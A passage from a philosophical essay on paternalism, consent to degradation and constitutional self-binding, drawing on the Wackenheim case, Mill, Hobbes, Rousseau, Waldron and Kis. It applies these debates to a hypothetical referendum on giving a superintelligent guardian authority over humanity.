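Midtgaard defends interference of this kind, which he calls self-respect paternalism. In his main example, many women don't vote because they think politics is for men, and legislators compel them to vote so that they will come to see themselves as equals. The women may be excellent judges of their own interests but think those interests count for less than men's. Legislators who make a reckless motorcyclist wear a helmet, by contrast, think only that he misjudges risks, and he may have no doubt that he is as good as anyone else.

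Midtgaard admits that the legislators' policy is insulting in one respect. They think they understand the women's worth better than the women do, and they act on this without persuading them. He argues that the policy still isn't insulting overall, because it meets two conditions:

- The interference is necessary to establish or preserve an important part of the person's autonomy. Someone who thinks that her own good hardly matters has little reason to pursue plans of her own.
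- The interference has a respectful reason that treats people as equals. Here the reason is that the women's interests matter as much as anybody's.

Midtgaard borrows a contrast from Elizabeth Anderson to show how much the reason for a policy matters. Anderson thought it disrespectful to make people pay for health insurance on the grounds that they are too stupid to buy it themselves, but respectful to tax everyone for it on the grounds that everyone has a right to aid in an emergency. Midtgaard thinks a paternalistic reason can also be respectful if it affirms the equality of the person whose choice is overridden.

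Midtgaard tests his view on a woman who, after careful thought, has joined a religion which teaches that men's interests count for more than women's. He accepts that the state may take measures to change her beliefs. She would probably feel insulted, but he thinks this matters only if she would have good reason to feel that way. He relies on a demanding idea of autonomy, on which people aren't fully autonomous unless they hold certain egalitarian beliefs. That lets him discount her decision before weighing it. Someone who thinks that autonomy depends on how a person reached her beliefs will say that the state has overruled her religion.

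The necessity condition is also hard to meet. A woman who votes to avoid a fine, and votes as her husband tells her to, may learn very little about equality. Midtgaard could reply that his argument doesn't apply in such a case, but then it might not apply to many laws.

It applies more easily to the daughter. She can refuse to take over her father's life, tell him that his wishes matter to her, and offer to look after the bank account. This interferes with him very little, since nobody forces him to do anything. She also has a chance to persuade him, which the legislators gave up when they chose compulsion.

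### A man who wanted to be thrown

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began performing in discotheque shows in which customers threw him onto an air bed. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records that he wore protective gear and that the throws were short. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one of the shows, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence later did the same.

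Wackenheim challenged both bans and won. The administrative court in Versailles held that even a degrading show couldn't be banned without particular local circumstances, and the court in Marseille didn't think the show was degrading. On 27 October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned both decisions. It ruled that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect, so they could ban the show whatever the local circumstances.

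Patrick Frydman, the member of the court who gave it an independent opinion on the case, had recommended this result. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, argued that the show reduced a disabled person to a projectile. He rejected a comparison with the human cannonball at a circus, partly because the throwers were customers rather than trained performers, often more or less drunk, who picked Wackenheim up by a handle like a suitcase. Frydman considered Wackenheim's consent legally irrelevant because dignity was an absolute concept that couldn't vary with each person's opinion of it, just as a victim's submission to violence doesn't make the violence legal. He thought that Wackenheim's taking money for it, if anything, made things worse.

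Frydman also had an argument that didn't depend on Wackenheim's own good. He wrote that it would be shocking to let one person's advantage outweigh the need to prevent the humiliation of a whole community. The national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows, and so had Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism. Bernard Stirn, a former section president at the Conseil d'État, also gives both kinds of reason in *Le principe de dignité de la personne humaine* (2024). He says that the show mocked a category of people for their physical characteristics, and he quotes a standard legal commentary which holds that nobody can consent to his own degradation. These reasons would justify different bans, because the presence of an audience matters if the problem is mockery of a group, but the show would be just as objectionable without one if the problem is that people can't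 consent to their own degradation.

Wackenheim thought the ban was the real attack on his dignity. He had been lonely and unemployed before the shows, which gave him a place in a troupe, 20,000 francs a month and, for the first time in his life, real ambitions. Frydman conceded that this was morally embarrassing. The interior minister had urged mayors everywhere to ban the shows, but would have struggled to find Wackenheim another job, since the police, for instance, had a minimum height.

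Wackenheim took this argument to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. In July 2002 the Committee declared most of his complaints inadmissible and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory under article 26. The ban applied only to people with dwarfism, but the Committee held that there was an objective reason for this, since only they could be thrown. It also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, "which brings into play considerations of human dignity", and concluded that France hadn't discriminated.

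So the Committee never ruled that people cannot consent to their own degradation, and it didn't answer Wackenheim's claim about work. It explained why the ban affected only people with dwarfism, but not why being thrown is degrading.

Wackenheim doesn't seem servile when judged by the two questions about deference. He evidently knew he could stop, and someone who thought his own interests counted for little wouldn't have taken his country before a UN committee. He disagreed with the court about what his dignity required. The best argument for the ban is therefore the one about other people. If Cornell is right about unintended messages, Wackenheim could have taken part in an insult to people with dwarfism without believing the message.

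An uncomfortable consequence of that argument is that Wackenheim lost his living to protect the standing of a group, while the customers lost an evening's entertainment. The argument could also apply to many other performances, because people disagree about which ones demean a group. Frydman worried about censorship by France's 36,000 mayors and recalled that in 1924 the same court had upheld a ban on a boxing match partly for its brutality. According to Stirn, courts have relied on dignity only in exceptional cases. The Conseil d'État did so in 2014 to uphold bans on a show with racist and antisemitic content by the comedian Dieudonné, but not in 2016, when it considered bans on burkinis at the beach. The original ruling is still well known, and Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) held several days of talks on human dignity around its thirtieth anniversary.

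### Selling oneself

Unlike Wackenheim, who could have resigned after any show, a person who sells himself into slavery can't later quit. John Stuart Mill discussed this contract in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that someone who wants to do something dangerous should normally be warned and then allowed to go ahead, but that the law was right not to enforce a slavery contract. Mill argued that we respect a man's choices about his own life because we value his liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so the reason for respecting his choices can't also be a reason for enforcing this one. Rousseau had made a related objection to a whole people giving itself to a king.

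Mill's argument means only that nobody may force the man to return to a master he has left. He may still obey a master for as long as he likes, and the argument doesn't require him to have a low opinion of himself.

Some libertarians think Mill has this backwards. Robert Nozick believed that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, argues that the idea of unsellable rights, as commonly understood, is almost the opposite of private property and free enterprise. He reasons that a man who owns himself should be able to sell himself. In a passage quoted in *Walter Block*, a hostile essay from the Center for Stateless Society, Mr A sells himself to Mr B, tires of the drudgery and runs away. Block says an enforcement agency should catch and return him, because he is a valuable piece of B's property and has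 stolen himself by running away.

Murray Rothbard, another libertarian, objected that A can't hand over his will. A still has to decide each day whether to obey, so B can't buy his obedience as he could buy a horse. Block grants that a person can't transfer his will but would still send A back to B. They disagree about whether a past signature entitles B to use force against a man who now refuses. Unlike Standing and Lawlor's patients, who could cancel once they were well, A can never cancel.

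The case for enforcement looks stronger if A has an admirable motive. Suppose A is a father who sells himself to pay for an operation that will save his child. If courts won't enforce the contract, nobody will pay him, and the child will die. He needn't be servile by Hill's standards, since he may understand and value his rights, and he gives them up out of love. Mill's objection still applies, because needing money for the operation doesn't justify letting a master decide for the next forty years where he lives and whom he sees. A loan against his future wages would also cost him a great deal, but he could still change jobs, move house or marry.

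Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt go further than Mill and say that consenting to slavery doesn't waive any of a person's rights against the master. They compare rights that nobody can waive to the case of a healthy man who volunteers his heart to cure a stranger's mild arrhythmia. They think the surgeon would be a murderer even with the man's informed consent, and that the man would wrong himself. They don't insist on where to draw the line, and they would allow a person to give his heart for a good enough cause. The father's case is therefore less clear than the volunteer's, because the father gets something of enormous value in return.

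### Three faults in one signature

A demeaning choice may rest on a false belief about one's own worth, send a public message that lowers other people like oneself, or take away one's standing to choose again. Each of these faults can occur without the others, but they often occur together, as they would if a member of a despised caste sold himself at a public auction because he thought he was fit for nothing else.

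| Person | False belief about own worth | Public message about others | Loss of standing to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential Wife | Yes | Not if the marriage stays private | Not if she can leave |
| Wackenheim | Apparently not | Yes, according to Frydman | No |
| Father who sells himself | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Patient who trusts her doctor's training | No | No | No |

Different faults in a choice need different remedies. A good friend might talk the Deferential Wife out of her belief, but the father has no such belief to correct. He needs a contract he can end. A right to resign wouldn't have satisfied the critics of Wackenheim's show, since he already had one. Singer's argument is relevant only to wrongs against oneself. If a choice insults other people, the person who makes it can't release herself from their complaint.

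The widower's paper could have any of these faults, depending on how he words it. If he admits only that he can't resist a persuasive caller, and a court can end the arrangement, it has none of them. But suppose his bank accepts only its own printed form, which begins by stating that people over seventy can't manage money. He could sign it to get the help he needs without believing that statement, and his neighbours of seventy-five could still resent his signature. The ballots that declare humans bad judges are like the bank's form, except that they describe everyone.

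## Can a people bind itself as Ulysses did?

Unlike one person's signature, a vote can commit a whole people. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a people can hand itself over to a ruler and then has no right to complain about how he treats it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in 1762 that only a mad people would do this, and that its madness would give the ruler no right to rule. Both were writing about total submission, but modern philosophers have mostly discussed a milder case, in which a people adopts a constitution to stop itself from passing certain laws. They disagree about whether this is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast or like one group of people tying up another.

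### What subjects can't complain about

Hobbes thought that people without a government live in constant fear of one another. To escape this fear, they agree among themselves to let one man or assembly, the sovereign, act for them all in matters of peace and safety. In the words of *The Sovereign*, a modern English version of one of his chapters, they submit "their judgments to his judgment". Each of them then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does. Hobbes concluded in *Part II* of *Leviathan* that a subject who complains of injury from the sovereign "complaineth of that whereof he himselfe is Author". He added that the subject can't accuse himself of injury either, because nobody can injure himself.

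Rousseau's reply is in *The Social Contract*. The jurist Hugo Grotius had asked why, if a man may make himself a slave, a whole people may not make itself subject to a king. Rousseau denied that a man may make himself a slave. He thought that to renounce liberty is to renounce one's quality as a human being, because a person whose will isn't free can no longer be responsible for anything. Someone who gives himself away for nothing is out of his mind, and a nation that did the same would be "a people of madmen". Grotius's defenders could say that the people get peace in return. Rousseau answered that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave also lived in peace while they waited their turn to be eaten. (They were Ulysses and his crew.)

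Rousseau's joke about the cave doesn't apply to the guardian in the vote, which is benevolent and keeps to its mandate. Its wards would get something valuable in return, so he would have to rely on his claim about liberty.

Hobbes also believed that there are some things people can't give away, such as the right to resist someone who is trying to kill them. He and Rousseau disagreed about whether the right to govern oneself is another. Hobbes thought that people can transfer it, and that they remain the authors of what the sovereign does with it even thirty years later. Rousseau thought that people who give up their freedom can no longer be the authors of anything, so their submission is their last free act and everything after it is the master's doing. Rousseau's argument applies most directly to version 4 of the guardian vote, the only permanent one.

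Even if Hobbes was right, his argument doesn't extend from injury to insult. He used "injury" only for an act that the doer had no right to do, and he allowed that a sovereign "may commit Iniquity". Suppose a king with full authority orders all his subjects to wear badges calling them idiots. On Hobbes's view he does them no injury, but his authority doesn't make the badges any less insulting. If anything, it makes the insult worse, because every subject is now an author of it. Hobbes also held that the law of nature forbids people to show contempt for one another by "deed, word, countenance, or gesture", and he thought this law applied to sovereigns too, so the king would be breaking it.

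Still, Hobbes's subjects don't insult themselves merely by choosing a ruler. In the chapter that opens *Thomas Hobbes' Leviathan*, an online selection from the book, he says that nature has made people "so equall, in the faculties of body, and mind". They need a sovereign to settle their disputes, but he doesn't have to be wiser than they are, so they could choose him by lot. The reason on the first ballot, that states can't trust one another, is similar. On the other ballots, the reason for submitting to the guardian is that humans judge badly, and Hobbes's argument doesn't remove that insult.

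### Rules that let people act together

A constitution entrenches a rule by making it harder to change than an ordinary law. Many constitutions also let judges strike down laws that break the entrenched rules, a power called judicial review. Most people alive today live under such arrangements. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, reports that at least 183 countries have adopted entrenched bills of rights in recent decades, and that 101 of the 106 constitutions ratified between 1985 and 2008 gave courts the final say on whether laws comply.

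In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the legal theorist Stephen Holmes asked why rules ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over the living. His epigraph was Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. But as the philosopher János Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Holmes thought that a people needs some of these constraints to have a will at all. A crowd needs a procedure before it can decide anything. If a parliament had to agree before every vote on how to count the votes, it would need to vote on that too, and could never decide anything. By making the procedure hard to change, one generation gives the next the ability to act together.

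The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, the best-known critic of entrenched rights, replied that Ulysses ruled out one act, swimming to the island, whereas a people that settles how to vote rules out no decision, since any decision it reaches by that procedure will be valid. Holmes's argument therefore works better for a rule about how parliament votes than for a rule that parliament may never restrict speech.

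It also supports only one version of the guardian. The vetoes in version 1 would let governments that distrust one another act together in a way they currently can't. Version 3 wouldn't add such an ability, because people already have ways of deciding on budgets and schools, and the guardian would replace them.

### Elster's second thoughts

Many writers have nevertheless compared constitutions to Ulysses's rope. Christina Rothwell collects several examples in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), a dissertation on what it means for a people to commit itself. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions chains that men put on while they are sane, so as not to die "by a suicidal hand in their frenzy". Friedrich Hayek described a constitution as Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster suggested that even regular elections could be a way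 for voters to protect themselves from their impulsiveness.

Elster took this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind", he wrote. He had come to think that treating a society as one very large person is misleading, and that constitutions may bind other people instead of those who make them. Spinoza had compared Ulysses to a king who tells his judges to ignore any unlawful order he might later give. The comparison works for a king because he is one man guarding against his own orders. But the men who wrote the American constitution bound women and enslaved people, who had no say in it, as well as everyone born since.

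Elster also doubted that constitutions can bind anyone. Ulysses couldn't untie himself, but if the parliament, the army and most citizens stop obeying a constitution, usually nobody is left to make them. A superintelligent guardian could hold people to what they had voted for. But that would make Elster's other worry more serious, because the guardian would also bind those who had voted no and, every year, more people who had never voted on it.

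### Mistrusting the people who have the rights

Waldron's criticism starts from his argument, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, that to call someone a bearer of rights is to express "a measure of confidence in that person's moral capacities". We let people decide what to say and whom to marry because we think they can weigh their own interests responsibly against those of others. Taking part in lawmaking requires the same ability. Yet someone who entrenches a right trusts citizens enough to give them the right but not enough to let them decide what it covers. In 1993 Waldron called this attitude "a combination of self-assurance and mistrust", in a passage that appears in an online summary of *A Rights-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (2021). Such a person is sure that her own wording is correct and that any change by a later legislature will probably be misguided or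 ill-meant.

He also calls it "something of an insult" to give a few judges the final decision when citizens disagree about their rights. *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* (Kaufman and Runnels, 2016) quotes this remark before arguing against him. The Spanish legal philosopher Macario Alemany quotes a fuller version in *Democracia versus Constitución*, where Waldron says that a person who has no part in a decision feels that others have judged her sense of justice inadequate, on a matter in which she has as much at stake as anyone. She knows that her one vote among millions would have made almost no difference, but she is asking only to be treated the same as everyone else.

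In Waldron's best example, British politicians can't agree on how to reform elections, so the Queen simply announces a new voting system, and it really is the most democratic one. New Zealanders settled the same question with two referendums, separated by a year or so of public education and debate. Waldron thinks the British have lost something even though the Queen was right. Citizens who choose badly can at least take comfort in having made their own mistake. The loss comes from who made the decision, so the guardian could be right every time without making up for it.

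Kaufman and Runnels object that Waldron assumes most citizens are committed to individual and minority rights, an assumption they find highly implausible. Waldron does say, in his later essay *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), that his case depends on conditions such as democratic institutions in good working order. For a minority whose neighbours despise it, an entrenched right may matter more than being trusted. Waldron's answer in the earlier work is that judges come from the same society, so if its majority is full of contempt, we should doubt its courts too. That may be true of human judges, but it doesn't obviously apply to a benevolent machine. If citizens were as bad as Waldron's critics fear, the guardian would protect minorities better than any court.

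Another objection is that mistrust isn't insulting at all. In *The labors of justice*, the philosopher Jeffrey Howard discusses Niko Kolodny's argument that it isn't obviously wrong to suggest that someone will probably vote for unjust laws, especially if the evidence supports it. Howard accepts this but finds a different insult in political exclusion. He argues that everyone has a duty to help create a just society, so anyone who shuts some people out of politics is telling them that justice isn't their business. Those people would have grounds for complaint even if nobody doubted their judgment.

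Under this version of the insult, delegating power is not always insulting. Citizens let central banks set interest rates because economists do it better. Howard sees no disrespect in that, provided that it serves justice and that citizens can take the power back as soon as they think it no longer does. In principle he would accept a permanent transfer if it produced more justice, but he thinks it irresponsible in practice, since all humans make mistakes and someone must be able to review them. A supporter of version 4 could answer that the guardian makes far fewer mistakes. But the voters who judge it so reliable are human, and they could not correct that judgment later.

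### Seventy-one per cent

Citizens who vote for a bill of rights might say they mistrust only themselves. Ronald Dworkin, Waldron's main opponent, used a similar argument when Britain was considering a bill of rights. González-Ricoy reports that Dworkin cited a 1986 poll in which 71% of British people thought it would improve their democracy. Dworkin didn't regard a poll as proof, but he thought nobody could call the bill undemocratic if support for it lasted through a long public debate.

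Waldron replied that how people adopt an arrangement doesn't determine what kind of arrangement it is. If they voted for a dictatorship, democratic principles might give us a reason to let them have it, but it would still be a dictatorship. González-Ricoy agrees about political rights, such as the right to vote, but not about others. Belgium's electoral law, for example, is democratic because of its contents, and would be no matter who had introduced it. But a right to privacy or to clean air has little to do with the form of government. González-Ricoy argues that whether an entrenched right of that sort is democratic depends mainly on whether people adopted it democratically.

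By this standard, the 70% who vote for a guardian can make some versions democratic but not others. A ban on engineered pandemics is much like an environmental right, and a vote could give it democratic standing. Version 3 changes the form of government, because it changes who decides all major public questions. The vote would show that people wanted this, and perhaps that they should get it, but they would no longer govern themselves on those questions.

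### People who disagree aren't drunk

Waldron also objects to the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses can dismiss his later begging because the song caused it. But a country's founders might entrench a right to carry guns, and two centuries later most citizens, after long debate, might want to restrict it. Those citizens have thought about the matter and reached a different conclusion, as some of the founders' contemporaries may have done. Waldron sees no reason to count the founders' majority as the people's true voice and the later majority as a lapse. He complains that the comparison turns constitutions into "a form of immunization against madness" and treats the people who disagree as mad.

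Groups do panic, but panics pass, and Waldron thinks a legislature can deal with them by slowing itself down. It might require a second vote after six months, or refuse to reopen a question for some years after settling it. These measures leave the decision with the people and don't imply that one side has become irrational.

Waldron also argues that people can put rights to a vote and still take them seriously. US Supreme Court judges settle their disagreements about rights by voting, sometimes five to four. People accept that the judges take rights seriously, and he asks why the same isn't true of millions of citizens who vote on rights.

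Finally, Ulysses's crew carried out precise orders, whereas judges must use their own judgment to decide what a phrase such as "cruel and unusual punishment" means. As Alemany explains, Waldron compares a constitutional court to a friend who keeps a drunk driver's keys. We assume that the friend is always sober, but on a question of rights the driver may be sober too, and may simply have changed his mind.

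### Binding without madness

Kis agrees with Waldron that a people disagrees with itself and that judges use their own judgment, but he argues that these differences matter less than Waldron thinks. He points out that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. A parliament is a tiny minority of the citizens, and most citizens may disagree with it on a given law. Its members also vote as they think best instead of following orders. Rousseau accepted this consequence and said that a people that lets representatives make its laws has put itself into servitude.

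To avoid Rousseau's conclusion, Kis looks for what is essential in the story of Ulysses. Someone who has to coordinate decisions over time or among people expects to make some bad ones, so he lets somebody else stop him and keeps that helper under control. Ulysses expects to decide badly because he will be out of his mind, and he controls the helper by giving exact orders. Kis thinks that both details can change. Sane people may still prefer a procedure that restricts them if it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions.

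He has to show that some procedures really are better in this way, even though people disagree about which decisions are correct. His test case is the idea that all citizens should vote directly on every law. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to support it. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking it. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters is right more than 99.9% of the time.

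Kis objects that the 55% won't stay fixed. Understanding a tax bill takes as much effort in a large country as in a small one, but the effort is worth less because one vote has almost no chance of deciding the result. Most people sensibly spend their time on other things. Their mistakes may not cancel out either. Taxpayers tend to underestimate what public services cost, for example, so they ask for more of them than they otherwise would. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 will almost always be wrong.

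Members of parliament have time and paid advisers, and their votes have a realistic chance of mattering. They also need support from people unlike themselves. Kis concludes that a self-governing people has good reason to leave legislation to them. This does not insult the voters, because he holds that any reasonable citizen could understand the most complex political questions if she had enough information. A voter who prefers representatives is admitting only that her job and other commitments take up her time. If she won a seat, she would have the same advantages as they do.

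Kis's argument does not favour version 3, even though a superintelligent guardian would do better than any parliament on the test of which procedure reaches correct decisions. The guardian's advantage would come from its abilities, not its position, and no citizen could gain it by winning an election. Kis also holds that a people governs itself only if its citizens ultimately rule their officials and its laws treat everyone with equal concern and respect.

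Kis thinks a voter loses something when her representative ignores her wishes, even if he ignores everyone's equally and she couldn't have given him orders anyway. Kis asks us to imagine a machine that counts the votes and now and then reverses the result at random. It treats all voters alike, but they are hardly governing themselves. A guardian that decided wisely would be much better to live under, but it could have the same fault if what people intended by their votes made no difference to what it did.

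### Paternalism without insult?

Alemany defends constitutions differently, by admitting that they are paternalistic. He calls an argument paternalist if it reasons that people want or need something, that a certain measure is necessary to secure it, that they don't see this or lack the will to act on it, and that others may therefore impose the measure on them. He finds this reasoning behind many defences of entrenched rights. The legal philosopher Francisco Laporta, a critic of entrenchment, has called it a "gigantic act of paternalism". Alemany thinks Laporta is partly right, and that defenders prefer to talk about Ulysses because precommitment sounds better than paternalism.

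But Alemany thinks the paternalism can be justified if it protects something important enough, such as basic liberties but not the colour of the flag. He also denies that it has to insult anyone. Everybody has a limited understanding and a weak will, and it would be irrational to design institutions for people who don't. We can read a constitution charitably, as the work of rational citizens who knew their weaknesses and took precautions. When we read it this way, we compliment them on their good sense, as we would a man who leaves his car at home before a party.

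The charitable reading depends on what the precaution assumes about people. Alemany discusses Ernesto Garzón Valdés, who would put basic goods beyond the reach of any vote and says that anyone who fails to see their importance can count as a "basic incompetent". That is a much harsher judgment than saying that majorities sometimes panic. A larger precaution also implies a larger admission, as when a man sells his car and never drives again instead of leaving it at home before a party. "Humans judge badly" could be a modest admission of the kind Alemany describes, but a superintelligent guardian is so large a remedy that this is hard to believe.

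Alemany also argues that judges who strike down a law are being paternalistic towards the majority in parliament, not towards citizens. The judges may even protect citizens from paternalism, for instance by annulling a law that interferes with private life. This reply is weaker, because if most citizens campaigned for a law against burning the flag and elected a parliament to pass it, they will reasonably take a ruling that strikes it down as a rejection of their judgment.

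### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

Rothwell thinks that nearly everyone in this debate wrongly assumes that only the person who is committed can create the commitment. Critics say that a constitution isn't a real commitment for people who didn't choose it, and defenders look for some sense in which they did. Rothwell argues that whether people are committed is often outside their control. In her view, Elster should have questioned whether his theory of how individuals bind themselves covered every kind of commitment, instead of giving up the idea of constitutional commitment when it didn't fit.

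Rothwell's view has some merit. A woman may be committed to caring for a brother she never chose, and the view might similarly explain how a constitution can have a claim on people born long after its adoption. But it doesn't explain who may enforce the commitment or who decides what it requires, which are the questions Waldron cares about. It also makes the vote on the guardian less important. If people can be committed without choosing, no vote is needed to commit them, and supporters could no longer use the vote to distinguish their guardian from one that simply took over.

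In a lecture at Oxford in November 2025, the political scientist Pelc asked which Ulysses the crew should trust. The crew were well placed to judge, because they had heard Ulysses's order before the song began, they could see him change at exactly the moment Circe had predicted, and the wax kept the song from affecting them.

This is less clear when a people tries to bind itself. Supporters of a constitutional rule think the people who wrote it were like the sober Ulysses, while opponents think they were prejudiced and later generations have come to their senses. The two sides don't agree on when the temptation began. There is also no separate crew, because the judges and soldiers who have to enforce the rule belong to the same public and have been exposed to the same temptation.

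The temptations Pelc had in mind are easier to recognize. The University of Oxford's announcement of the *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* mentions governments that print money before an election, impose tariffs to please domestic lobbies or stir up a majority against a minority. In these cases the leaders gain and the public is worse off. A rule that stops ministers from printing money is more like passengers tying up a captain who has been selling their food than like Ulysses having himself tied up. It implies nothing about the passengers' judgment. Another question in the lecture was when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become a form of domination. For a people, the answer depends partly on whom the rule restrains. Version 1 mainly restrains leaders with missiles and the few people who could create a plague, while version 3 restrains everybody who would otherwise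 have had a say.

A guardian would in one respect make an ideal crew, because human panic and prejudice need not affect it, just as wax kept Ulysses's sailors from hearing the Sirens. But it would still have to decide whether people who wanted to change course had been swayed by panic or prejudice or had simply reconsidered. A guardian that ruled because humans judge badly would always have a reason to suspect that they had been swayed.

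### A text and a free hand

Ulysses's order left his crew almost nothing to decide. Judges have more freedom, but they must still explain how their ruling follows from the text. Under version 3 the guardian would have no text to apply. It would consider each major question afresh and do what it judged best, as if Ulysses had told the crew to sail wherever they thought he ought to go. Waldron's complaint that judges aren't simply following orders would apply much more strongly to the guardian.

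The text also gives critics something to argue from. When a court misreads a constitution, a law student can point to the passage and may well be right, and dissenting judges often publish opinions explaining the mistake. Without a text, critics could argue only about whether the guardian's decision was wise, which it is supposed to judge better than any of them. They could still disagree, but they would have to admit that they were probably wrong.

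Alemany mentions other limits on judges that make their power easier to accept. They can't go looking for bad laws but must wait for somebody to bring a case, so they usually side with one group of citizens against another, like a referee whom both teams agreed to in advance. They answer questions of principle, such as whether one right outweighs another in a given case, and leave the budget to politicians. Elected politicians often help to choose them. Waldron adds, in a different argument, that judges live under their own rulings, since a judge who narrows a right narrows it for himself as well. The guardian in version 3 would act on its own initiative, on any question large enough to matter, and would not have to live under its own decisions.

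Version 1 looks much more like the order Ulysses gave his crew. Whether someone is launching a nuclear missile is a question of fact. Deciding whether a laboratory is engineering a pandemic or testing a vaccine may take some interpretation, but no more than courts do every day.

Supporters of version 3 could try to close the gap by writing the guardian a constitution. Citizens could then accuse it of misreading the text, and amend the text if they disliked the result. A constitution would be a real improvement, but it would be hard to write. If it were precise enough to settle what the guardian should do about every treaty, tax and school, it would amount to a complete set of laws, and the people who wrote it would have done most of the governing themselves. An instruction simply to promote human welfare would leave everything to the guardian's judgment.

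People who live under a constitution still govern themselves. They pass laws, argue about what the constitution means and occasionally amend it, so they regularly exercise their judgment even though the constitution reflects some mistrust of it. Alemany quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a vast, mild power that looks after its citizens' security, pleasures and business. Tocqueville wrote that this power would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but that it tries instead to keep them in childhood permanently.

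## Who could consent for humanity, and what happens to those who refuse?

When a parliament signs a treaty, few doubt that it can act for the country, even if they may argue about whether it should have signed. Humanity has no parliament, so a guardian with authority over everyone would have to base its claim on a count of votes, and it matters whose votes are counted.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people alive are children and 70 are adults. If every adult votes and 70% of them say yes, 49 people have voted for the guardian and 21 against. Those 49 are a large majority of the voters but less than half of the people the guardian would look after. The proportion then shrinks as voters die and people who never voted grow up. Eighty years after the vote, the youngest surviving voters would be 98, and under version 4 almost nobody alive would have authorized the guardian.

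### Those who said yes, those who said no and those who had no vote

The 49 authorized their guardian, as the widower did. Under versions 2, 3 and 4, they also approved a description of humans, including themselves, as bad judges.

For the 21, much depends on whom the guardian is protecting when it overrules them. Suppose a general who voted no tries to launch a missile, and the guardian stops him under version 1. It does so to protect the people the missile would have hit, so he can't complain of paternalism. The veto also protects him, without his permission, from other people's missiles, but that is a small imposition and doesn't imply that his judgment is bad.

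Under version 3, the guardian decides how to spend the taxes of the 21 and how to run their schools, partly for their own good and because they supposedly have poor judgment. The 21 are like a healthy woman whose neighbours vote to put her son in charge of her money because they are pleased with how their own sons handle theirs.

Letting the 21 opt out would remove much of this insult. It wouldn't work for version 1, because exempting one laboratory that wanted to engineer a plague would leave everybody exposed. Under version 3, a town that voted no could keep control of its schools but not set its own treaty policy, though the ballot doesn't offer even this partial opt-out.

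Deciding for the 30 children isn't insulting at first, since somebody has to. Whether it becomes insulting depends on whether it stops. Under the first three versions, a child who is eight when the vote is held can take part in the first renewal, and a newborn can take part in the second, at 20. Under version 4, the guardian has the same authority over her at 40 as it had when she was four.

### Can humanity decide anything?

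If humanity itself chose the guardian, the split between the 49 and the 21 might matter less. When a company signs a lease, the directors who voted against it can't say the company never agreed. But this comparison works only if humanity is an agent, as a company arguably is.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply the same conditions for agency to groups as to anything else. An agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and it can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. A group is an agent if its organization gives it reasonably stable and consistent beliefs and goals and enables it to act on them.

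Voting isn't enough to make a group consistent. Suppose all 70 adults agree that a guardian is worth having if humans judge badly or if states can't trust one another, and not otherwise. They then disagree about the facts:

| Claim | Adults who accept it | Adults who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans judge badly | 25 | 45 |
| States can't trust one another | 24 | 46 |
| We should have a guardian | 49 | 21 |

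The 49 yes voters are the 25 who accept only the claim about judgment and the 24 who accept only the claim about states. The majority wants a guardian, but more than a bare majority rejects each of the only two reasons for having one, even though every individual is consistent. A company board in this position could revise one of its votes. List and Pettit think a group needs some such procedure to count as an agent, and humanity has none.

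The example also bears on whether humanity would be insulting itself. If these people voted on version 2, a ballot declaring that humans judge badly would pass with 70% support, even though 64% of adults didn't believe that claim.

Perhaps humanity could become an agent. Rovane (2014), who criticizes List and Pettit's view of the individual, argues that an agent's rational unity is always a product of effort and will. If so, people could work towards that unity by building a world assembly and courts that kept their decisions consistent, but a single referendum would be a very small start. Hobbes thought a crowd needs only a single representative to become one person. On that view, humanity would become an agent when the guardian took office, which is too late for it to have chosen the guardian. The guardian would also speak for humanity on whether it felt insulted.

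### Walking together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has a less demanding account of how people act as one. On her account, two people who go for a walk together have a joint commitment. Each has openly shown that she is ready to commit herself with the other, and both know it. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if one walks off ahead, the other is entitled to object. Large groups can also have joint commitments, including one to accept the result of a vote.

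On Gilbert's account, some of the 21 might therefore be committed too. A woman who campaigned against the guardian, promised to respect the result and lost has committed herself along with the winners. But another no voter may have announced that no referendum could give a machine authority over her, and voted only because staying at home wouldn't have exempted her. Hobbes would still have considered her bound. He held that anyone who joins the assembly tacitly agrees to accept the majority's decision, and that the others may justly destroy anyone who still refuses it. But voting no is weak evidence that she agreed to this.

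The 30 children and everyone unborn have shown no readiness to commit themselves, so at best this is a joint commitment of 70 people in every 100. Gilbert also says the parties to a joint commitment can cancel it together, but under version 4 the guardian would stay even if all of them wanted to cancel.

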